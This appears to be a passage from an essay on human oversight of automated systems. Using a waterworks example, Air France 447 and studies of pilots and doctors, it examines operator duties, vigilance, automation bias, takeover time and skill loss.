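Another explanation for unclear duties is that nobody can list every rare event in advance. *The ironies of human factors* argues that work as people do it will always differ from work as people imagine it, because conditions are never stable or fully predictable. This explains why a list of emergencies will never be complete, but not why everyday duties such as monitoring are vague. Listing an event also does not always make the operator's duties clear. Aviation already had a procedure for aircraft that lose their radios, yet Dekker and Woods's participants disagreed about what the pilot would actually do.

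Some omissions involve information the manufacturer already had. *The ironies of human factors* discusses the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which hidden software pushed the plane's nose down. The pilots had no script for this because nobody had told them or their airlines that the software existed. Boeing could have described it, and had also insisted that pilots who knew earlier 737s needed no further training.

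This case suggests that duties may also stay vague because vagueness suits the organisation. A company that sets a threshold for stopping production has to admit how much risk it will accept. If it tells operators to use their judgement instead, it leaves that decision, and possibly the blame, with them. Woods came across commercial reasons for keeping users uninformed. He had heard developers worry that good explanations of a program's reasoning would help competitors. Some also feared that users who learned too much from the explanations would leave and compete with the company.

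These are one researcher's recollections, and an organisation may benefit from a vague duty without having planned it. Neglect of the operator during design is better documented and probably explains more everyday cases. A simple way to tell the explanations apart is to ask the organisation to define the duty more clearly. A designer who overlooked the problem can usually do so, and one who faces real uncertainty can at least say what is uncertain. If managers refuse to put any answer in writing, the vagueness is probably useful to them.

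### How much to leave open

Clearer duties are not always better. *The ironies of human factors* cites evidence that departing from the rules can be safer than following them, especially in unusual situations. It argues that systems work largely because people adapt to what the designers failed to imagine, and operators often develop their own arrangements to cover the gaps. Rules that removed this flexibility could leave the operator helpless when something new happened.

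Research on role ambiguity offers some support. Bauer and Simmon describe Singh's 1998 mail survey of sales and marketing professionals. Singh concluded that reducing ambiguity helps only up to a point, beyond which detailed procedures are likely to increase tension and make people more inclined to quit, especially in jobs with little variety or feedback. Much monitoring work also has little variety or feedback, but a salesperson's job differs from an operator's in so many ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

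An operator can have freedom without having unclear duties. Jackson and Schuler found that workers with more autonomy reported less role ambiguity (−0.39), and so did workers in organisations with more formal rules (−0.49). An operator can know exactly what result she is responsible for and by when she must act, and still decide how to achieve it and whether to act sooner. If a decision depends on her judgement, the written duty should assign it to her and ensure she has the information and authority to make it.

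### Rewriting a vague duty

Suppose the waterworks currently tells its operator to "monitor automatic dosing and intervene if necessary". A version that somebody could check might read as follows, with invented figures:

- *Who:* The operator whose name is on the control-room board has this duty until another operator signs for it.
- *What to watch:* Every 30 minutes, she compares the chlorine reading with the target of 0.8 milligrams per litre and looks at what the computer is doing to correct any difference.
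- *When to act:* She takes over if the reading stays below 0.5 for ten minutes, or if the computer has raised the dose three times without any effect. She may take over earlier if she thinks the water is at risk.
- *How to act:* She presses the manual button, waits until the panel shows that she has control, and sets the last dose that worked.
- *Which goal comes first:* She may interrupt the supply to keep the water safe. She does not need permission, and her managers will not count the lost output against her.
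- *What to record:* She logs each check and the reason for each takeover.

The new version is much longer, mostly because it includes decisions that the old wording left to the operator. The waterworks' engineers would need to choose the figures, and its managers would need to agree to the lost output. They may find that they disagree, which would mean the operator had already been working under conflicting expectations.

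A supervisor can check much of this duty from the log, but it is also worth testing the wording before anyone relies on it. She could separately show two operators the same recorded incident and ask each when they would take over. Their answers may differ within the limit, because the duty allows for judgement. If either would wait past the limit, the wording needs more work.

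## Checking whether a person can do the monitoring

The rewritten duty tells the waterworks operator what to watch and when to act, but she may still be unable to do it. Monitoring makes four demands on her, and a designer can check each one:

1. *She has to know what correct behaviour looks like.* If the target changes with the state of the river, she needs training or a display that shows the current one.
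2. *She has to look often enough.* How often depends on how quickly a fault can do harm.
3. *She has to recognise a departure.* Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it. If a dosing pipe leaks, the computer pumps harder and the chlorine reading stays normal until the pump can do no more.
4. *She has to have time to respond.* A fault she notices too late might as well have gone unnoticed.

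A designer can check the timing by adding up the delays. Under the rewritten duty, a fault that begins just after one check can go unseen for almost 30 minutes. If the screen shows only the current reading, the operator then waits ten minutes to confirm that it stays low, and she may need another five to get the pump under manual control. The total is almost 45 minutes in the worst case. If badly treated water reaches the first houses in 40 minutes, she can be too late even if she carries out the duty perfectly.

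Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds required a reliable automatic response. She wrote that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for rare signals. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth tested it by having people watch a pointer step round a blank dial and report its rare double steps. Their detection declined after about half an hour. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for much longer than that on a source where very little happens. She therefore considered it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities by eye, and wanted audible alarms to do it.

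Checking a reading every 30 minutes is less demanding than watching Mackworth's dial, because the operator can do other things in between. But she has to remember to check, and after two hundred normal readings she may look without taking the number in. Requiring her to log each reading does not solve this. Bainbridge called logging a classic way to make operators pay attention to a steady process, but pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A complete log is therefore evidence that the operator went to the screen, but not that she would have spotted a fault.

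Bainbridge also rejected the idea of keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often on purpose, since they would stop trusting it.

### Checking a computer that decides better

Companies often install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A computer with fully specified rules works faster than a person, uses more variables and applies more exact criteria, so the operator cannot confirm in real time that it is following the rules. She can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, her judgement of what is acceptable is unreliable too.

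The argument is strong for a controller that balances dozens of variables every second, but it fails when a result is easier to check than to produce. Drawing up a railway timetable is hard, but a clerk can check whether a finished one puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once. Similarly, the waterworks operator can test a sample by hand to find out whether the dose worked, even if she could not have calculated the dose.

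It also fails when the operator has information that the computer lacks, such as that a contractor is flushing the mains that afternoon. To save labour, some companies also automate decisions that people make well. The operator's judgement is then still good, at least until she loses the skill through lack of practice.

An easy check may cover only part of what matters, though. A timetable with no collisions can still leave passengers stranded, and a water sample taken at the plant doesn't measure water quality at the far end of town.

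Where the operator must check the details of each decision, Bainbridge wanted the computer to use methods and work at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. She also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

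Mackworth's watchers had nothing else to do, but most operators have several jobs at once. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor automation while doing other tasks. Forty people flew a simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking, a task like steering, and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

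For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this *complacency*, meaning here that a person monitors an automatic system too little to catch its failures. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so a good record may not be the only thing that leads people to monitor too little.

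When participants had only the monitoring to do, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. They could evidently recognise a failure, but they caught fewer when they had two other tasks to do at the same time. A designer who tests an operator on monitoring alone may therefore get a reassuring result that does not hold in a busy control room.

### Giving the task back for ten minutes

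If people monitor a task badly because they have stopped working on it, doing it by hand for a while might help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a similar simulation with three 30-minute sessions. This time the automatic task was checking the engines. Halfway through the second session, one group did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. The task stayed automatic throughout for the control groups.

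All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes with the automation. Two groups then did the task manually for ten minutes, and both detected significantly more failures afterward than before. At the waterworks, the operator might similarly read the sensors and look for faults herself for ten minutes in the middle of a shift.

The sessions ended about 40 minutes after the participants handed the task back to the automation, so the experiment did not test whether the benefit would last a whole shift or persist over months of repetition. Returning the task only to people who monitor badly is easier in a simulator, where the researchers know about every failure. A waterworks may have too few failures for anyone to tell which operators need the practice.

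Later research supports the general approach. Jessica Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies of adaptive automation from 2000 to 2025 and found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. This is only indirect evidence for a ten-minute return.

### When not checking is reasonable

The word "complacency" implies that the operator should have looked more often. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" when poor system design may be at fault (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

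The objection rests on how people should divide their attention. An operator with many things to watch should look most often at those that are likely to go wrong, and only rarely at a machine that almost never fails. Even if she divides her attention perfectly, she will miss some failures. To show that she was complacent, an investigator would first have to work out how often she should have looked at the machine.

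Investigators do not always check whether a person could have done the monitoring. According to Aerossurance, British rail investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents they examined going back to 2005, but a label that common probably explains little about any one case.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate the best pattern of checking for a flight simulation with one automated task. The researchers assigned penalties to the way participants divided their attention, then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them worse.

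### The cost of checking

A simple formula captures the main trade-off, whether the person is checking a pump or approving an AI agent's requests. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the machine has failed, *d* is the probability that the check would detect the failure, *L* is the loss that detection would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose an undetected failure costs $5,000.

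| Failure rate (*p*) | Detection (*d*) | Expected gain | Cost of check (*c*) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.6 | $6 | $4 | Yes |
| 0.001 | 0.6 | $3 | $4 | No |
| 0.002 | 0.3 | $3 | $4 | No |
| 0.001 | 0.6 | $3 | $2 | Yes |

If the operator detects 60% of failures and each check costs $4, checking breaks even at one failure in 750. If she is tired and detects only 30%, a check that was worth making may no longer be. A display that halves the time she needs for each check can make checking worthwhile again, and is probably more dependable than a reminder to be vigilant.

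The formula treats the failure rate and the detection rate as independent, but Mackworth's and Parasuraman's experiments give reason to doubt this. When failures become rarer, there is less to gain from checking for them. The operator may also get worse at detecting them, which would reduce the gain further.

The formula also leaves out the fact that the operator makes the effort, while the company or the town's residents bear most of the loss. It can be sensible for her to skip a check that they would want done, especially if her manager judges her on other work. An average is also a poor guide to a failure that could poison people. A waterworks might want to prevent such a failure even at a cost well above the expected gain.

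The operator seldom knows the failure rate either. A run of 500 good results would occur about 37% of the time if the rate were 0.002 and about 61% of the time if it were 0.001, so seeing such a run hardly helps her tell whether the machine is worth checking.

Finally, the formula treats each check as a separate decision, but a broken pump stays broken until someone notices, so the designer has to decide how often to check. In 1990 the statistician Hari Iyer derived the cheapest inspection interval for an automated process from its failure probability and the costs of inspection, repair and defective output.

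As a simpler example, suppose an inspection costs $4, the pump fails once in 1,000 hours on average, and each hour of unnoticed failure costs $500. Inspecting every *T* hours costs 4/*T* dollars an hour. Failures go unnoticed for half the interval on average, so they cost 0.001 × 500 × *T*/2 dollars an hour. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, at *T* = 4 hours. If the pump failed a quarter as often, the best interval would be eight hours. Better reliability therefore justifies fewer checks, as Moray and Inagaki argued, but not stopping them altogether.

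### Doctors checking AI advice

To use the formula, a designer needs a realistic figure for detection. Some of the best recent evidence comes from studies that gave doctors AI advice with deliberate mistakes. These studies examine *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It includes following wrong advice and overlooking problems that the machine did not flag.

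*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested score on a standard scale for breast images, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct scores with a right suggestion | Correct scores with a wrong suggestion |
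|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the scores right when the suggestion was wrong. According to the review, these percentages should not be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,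 against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI support reduced their accuracy below baseline.

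An experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) produced a much lower figure. Medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, and in 67 of 560 assessments they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. The paper puts automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among those where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. Experts under time pressure did not abandon correct judgements more often, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger.

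Some researchers suspect that experiments exaggerate automation bias because participants have little reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all gave experts tasks that fitted their work, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The medical results suggest that expertise and familiar work are not enough to prevent the bias, although doctors may well check more carefully when there is a real patient.

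Part of the effect may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. Checking the advice might therefore be about as difficult if a human adviser replaced the AI.

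People also defer more when a machine's output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This fits Bainbridge's argument, because an operator who struggles to check a decision can do little except accept it. The review also reports that showing the AI's reasons does not consistently help and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

Warnings about particular answers look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored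 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the cues together, so it does not show which of them helped. The cues also work partly by giving some of the checking to other models. The physician still has to decide how much to trust a green light, and all the models may make the same mistake.

### Testing the operator's monitoring

The waterworks can estimate how often its own operator catches faults by adding faults to a recorded shift and replaying it in a simulator. The operator should have her usual phone calls and paperwork during the test, which should last more than half an hour. The designer would record how many faults she catches and how long she takes to catch each one, then compare those times with how long it would take for the water to become unsafe.

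Such a test will probably overestimate the share of faults the operator would detect at work, because any practical test has to make faults far more common than they are there. If the real failure rate is one in 500 results, she would have to check about 10,000 results to see 20 failures. The designer should treat the measured detection rate as an upper limit, and add an alarm or an automatic shutdown if the plant would be unsafe at a lower detection rate.

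## Keeping the operator able to take over

An operator who notices a fault in time still has to deal with it, under unusual conditions and perhaps after months without dosing by hand. Bainbridge argued that a person taking over should be more skilled and less busy than the average operator. Automation tends to make the operator less skilled and busier, because skills fade without use and clumsy control creates extra work.

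### Comparing the time needed with the time available

To take over, the operator must notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, act, and stabilise the process. *Takeover time* here means the time from the first sign of trouble until the operator has stabilised the process. The designer has to compare it with the time before harm becomes unavoidable.

Suppose the chlorine pump at the waterworks stops, and a tank of treated water keeps the supply safe for another 40 minutes. The times in the table are invented.

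| Step | What the operator does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the alarm and gets to the panel | 1 |
| Understand | Works out whether the pump or the sensor has failed, and what the chlorine was doing beforehand | 10 |
| Decide | Chooses between dosing by hand and shutting off the supply | 3 |
| Act | Gets the pump under manual control | 5 |
| Stabilise | Adjusts the dose until the chlorine level holds | 15 |

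The total is 34 minutes, which leaves six to spare. The least certain figure is the ten minutes for understanding. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has spent the morning on paperwork doesn't have that feel. If she needs 15 minutes to get it, the takeover takes 39 minutes and barely succeeds, and if she needs 30, it takes 54 and fails.

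The designer should time several operators and plan for the slow ones, since a plan that gives the average operator just enough time will fail for many others. To save time, the operator can first return to the last dose that worked and then look for the cause. This is only safe if the designer has checked that the old dose will do no harm while she investigates.

### How quickly the process fails

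Bainbridge matched the response to the speed of the failure and to how easily the process can stop.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| Harm follows within seconds | Respond automatically |
| There is some time, but not enough to work out the cause | Use a manual response that the operator has practised until it is automatic |
| The process can safely wait several minutes | Let the operator work out what is happening, then shut down by hand |

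The third response "buys time", in Bainbridge's phrase. Operators must practice it often on a realistic simulator, and engineers must understand the possible failures well enough to cover every type. If it takes more actions than a person can complete in time, the machine has to do some of them.

Aircraft are among the hardest cases because the crew can't shut the process down while they find out what has gone wrong. Someone or something has to keep the plane flying during that time.

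### Recovery after different degrees of automation

People are *out of the loop* when they have lost track of a process, or lost the skill to run it, because a machine has been running it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this by having people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program built to give specialist advice. When the system failed, people with less awareness of the situation took longer to make decisions.

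How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing, because people who only follow a machine's decisions think less for themselves. Strauch (2017), in a tribute to Bainbridge's paper, cites a similar result from an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which participants detected failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored automation.

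Both results support leaving the operator some role in choosing actions, as the meta-analysis of 18 experiments also suggested. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents intermediate levels of automation as one way to do this. But taking over requires more than a faster decision, because an operator who knows exactly what is happening may still lack the skill to correct the problem.

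### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot switched itself off, followed by the automatic control of engine thrust.

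| Seconds after the autopilot switched off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | One copilot says "I have the controls" |
| 11 | The other says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | The speed on the left-hand display becomes correct again |
| 46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| 97 | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 263 | The plane hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

When the automation handed steering and thrust back to the pilots, the flight controls also changed to a backup mode that no longer protected the plane from a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. The plane rolled about 8 degrees in two seconds before either pilot touched the stick, and in this mode it responded to sideways stick movements in an unfamiliar way.

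The copilots noticed the problem almost at once, completing the first step. They also recognised that the speed readings were wrong, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. By then the pilot who was flying had already pulled the nose up sharply, and the plane climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

The BEA did not consider the brief stall warnings common in such incidents dangerous, provided the crew maintained speed, pitch and thrust. In this case, the pilot's first control inputs took the plane outside its safe limits in less than a minute, so the crew were partly responsible for how little time they had. A designer who measures only how soon a person takes the controls would count this as a fast takeover.

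### What the Air France crew could see

The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the crew got no message about it. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and the messages changed quickly. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast. Another warning sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, making it harder to hear or think about anything else.

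Two further features could have misled the pilots about the stall. Guidance bars on the main display, which show a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and then came back on their own. At times they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system then treated its readings of the wing's angle as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose back up.

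Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. When the captain returned to the noisy cockpit, they told him they had "tried everything", and he did not identify the stall either.

The BEA blamed a combination of factors, including the pilot's inputs, the crew's failure to recognise the stall, poor coordination after the shock, the missing display of the airspeed fault, and a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. It also examined earlier incidents of unreliable airspeed in cruise and found that crews had never applied the emergency manoeuvre and many had doubted the stall warning. Because those flights had stayed close to their planned paths, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had assumed that the written procedure was controlling the risk.

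These earlier incidents are the best evidence against blaming the crash on two pilots' incompetence. The aviation system expected any crew to steady the plane, then diagnose the fault, then find the right procedure. The BEA pointed out that a crew that no longer understands the situation can fail at all three steps at once, so the later steps are not a backup for the first.

### Which skills pilots lose

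The copilot flying the plane had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, but his record showed only 16 landings and 18 take-offs. He had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The crash therefore partly reflects a gap in his training that more of his ordinary work would not have filled.

Bainbridge expected automation to erode two kinds of skill. The first is manual control, especially judging when and how far to move a control. An operator who is out of practice overshoots when moving a process to a new level and has to correct. She then can't easily tell whether the process is behaving strangely or she has misjudged her own action. The second is the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault and invent a response. People build this knowledge by trying things and seeing the results, and they retrieve it more easily when they use it often.

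In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested both kinds in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, using 16 airline pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls mostly well, even though only two of them ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They were somewhat rusty, and in one of the manual conditions they missed 12 of 32 speed targets while climbing away from an abandoned landing.

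The 16 pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, seven missed the point for abandoning the landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that would have announced them.

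| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Followed the false reading into trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Wrong heading | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong airspeed on every display | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The last fault resembled the one on Air France 447. Pilots again found it easier to notice the fault than to respond to it. All 16 noticed it and all but one diagnosed it, but 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half of the pilots set it off four or more times.

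Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates lose the ability to navigate without it. That is plausible, but the correlation could also arise because pilots who find a task hard to follow are more likely to let their minds wander. The study didn't test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who flew without automation, so it measured how well they performed but not how much skill they had lost. The second pilot in the simulator had also been told not to point out problems, which a real colleague would do.

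### Endoscopists before and after AI

Research on doctors comes closer to measuring a loss of skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. After the introduction, examinations were done with or without AI depending on the date. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

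The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

After AI was introduced, dates determined which patients had its help, but this observational study compared two periods, and other things could have changed between them. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and included more men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion* adds seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations.

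Endoscopists might also have found fewer growths because their workload increased, even if their skill was unchanged. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterward, including examinations with AI (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the finding but disputed its interpretation in a letter with the same title as the study. They described *skill reallocation*, in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to something else, such as inspecting the whole bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that proper trials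 should come next.

One such trial has since found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a rougher measure but needs no laboratory test.

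| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

While it was on, the AI helped the inexperienced group. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, after adjustment for differences between patients and endoscopists. But the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists also performed no more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

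The Norwegian trial is larger and its researchers planned it in advance, so it should count for more than the Polish comparison. But it had no group that worked without AI throughout. For now, a hospital has reason to measure how well its doctors perform without AI, but not to assume that a few months of using it will make them worse.

### Skills that people never learn

Operators can lose their manual skills after a plant is automated, but those who start work afterward never acquire them. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time were relying on former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

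*The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin on programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. On average, those assigned AI help later did worse at understanding the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors. Programmers need these skills to take over when an AI's code fails. In an exploratory analysis, those who used the AI in more mentally engaged ways tended to learn more, but this is weaker evidence than the main comparison because they may have been keener to learn anyway.

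Shen and Tamkin studied people learning something new, so their result is not evidence that experienced programmers lose what they know. The effect also seems to depend on how the help works. Trifonov and Levit cite a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI improved students' mathematics while they were using it but worsened their short-term performance without it. A tutor with safeguards, designed with teachers' input, largely avoided the loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better later performance among endoscopists who had trained with AI, but the study included only six people.

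### Practising in a simulator and on the job

A simulator lets people practise failures too dangerous or too rare to practise at work. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence.

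Air France 447 shows that practice can fail to prepare pilots for a real emergency. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous training season, but it included none of the error messages that filled the screen during the accident. The two copilots had practised stalls in the simulator at low altitude, with a warning they were expecting. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument failures did no better than the rest. The likely remedy is to vary the faults and introduce them without warning during other work, although neither source tested this.

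Bainbridge suggested that operators work manually for a short period in every shift. This may not preserve all their skills if the computer still works out what to do. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the guidance bars on, so they practised controlling the aircraft by hand while following the computer's steering guidance. Casner and colleagues doubted that this was enough to keep the pilots' instrument scanning sharp. A waterworks operator who sets a valve by hand to a figure on the screen would have the same problem, so she should work out the dose herself and then compare it with the computer's.

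Manual practice can also disadvantage people other than the operator. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods with the AI off, either in routine work or in simulation. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If a hospital gets that benefit, patients examined during manual practice lose it, but practising in simulation avoids this loss. In the Norwegian trial, however, the AI gave experienced endoscopists no measurable benefit, so their patients might lose little when it is off.

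### Better handovers and safe states

Practice does little good if the operator can't tell which response is needed. A handover display should therefore show the cause, if the machine has detected it, and which functions have stopped and which still work. On Air France 447, a message that the airspeed readings disagreed would have pointed the crew to the right procedure. At the waterworks, the panel could show that the pump has stopped, along with the last dose that worked, the recent trend and how many minutes of safe water remain.

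Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" instead of deteriorating gradually while the problem stays hidden. For plants whose operators rely on computer-generated displays, she favoured a suggestion to wire the main readings directly to the panel, so that operators could still see them if the computer failed. These measures help operators notice and understand a fault sooner, but they don't help with faults that no sensor detects, and they don't teach operators the skills they need for manual control.

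If a system can reach a safe state by itself, the operator has no time limit for taking over. If the chlorine pump stops, the waterworks could close its outlet automatically before the treated water runs out. The operator could then take an hour to find the cause. She would still have to restart the plant, and the town can't fight fires without water, so the designer would have to compare the harm from stopping with the harm from a failed takeover.

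If stopping the system is acceptable, that should come before the other remedies because it doesn't depend on the operator's skill that day. If the system has to keep running, the machine can sometimes hold it steady long enough for the operator to catch up, and the designer should spend the training budget on whatever the operator must do before that time runs out. Bainbridge noted that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least experience with real faults.

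### Counting retained skill as a result

Managers who judge an allocation only by how well the person and machine perform together can easily let the person's practice lapse. Trifonov and Levit propose *developmental function allocation*, which counts what people can still do without the machine as another outcome of the design. The abilities they list are understanding, justifying a decision, detecting errors, recovering from failure and adapting to new cases, and they warn against combining these in a single score. They would record separately whether the person has the authority and opportunity to use these abilities.

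Their position paper is about education, and they have not tested the proposal in a control room. Managers would also have to decide which skills are worth keeping, since nobody needs to preserve every task that a machine has taken over. They can start with the list of takeover duties and drop any skill that no duty requires.

Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. The waterworks could do the same by giving each operator a yearly simulator test without the software's advice. Trifonov and Levit point out that showing that someone has lost a skill takes a different comparison from showing that they never learned it. To detect a loss, the waterworks would need to test its present operators before it switches on the new computer. For operators who join later, it would need to compare their scores with those of people who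 learned the job by hand.

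## Writing responsibility into rules and law

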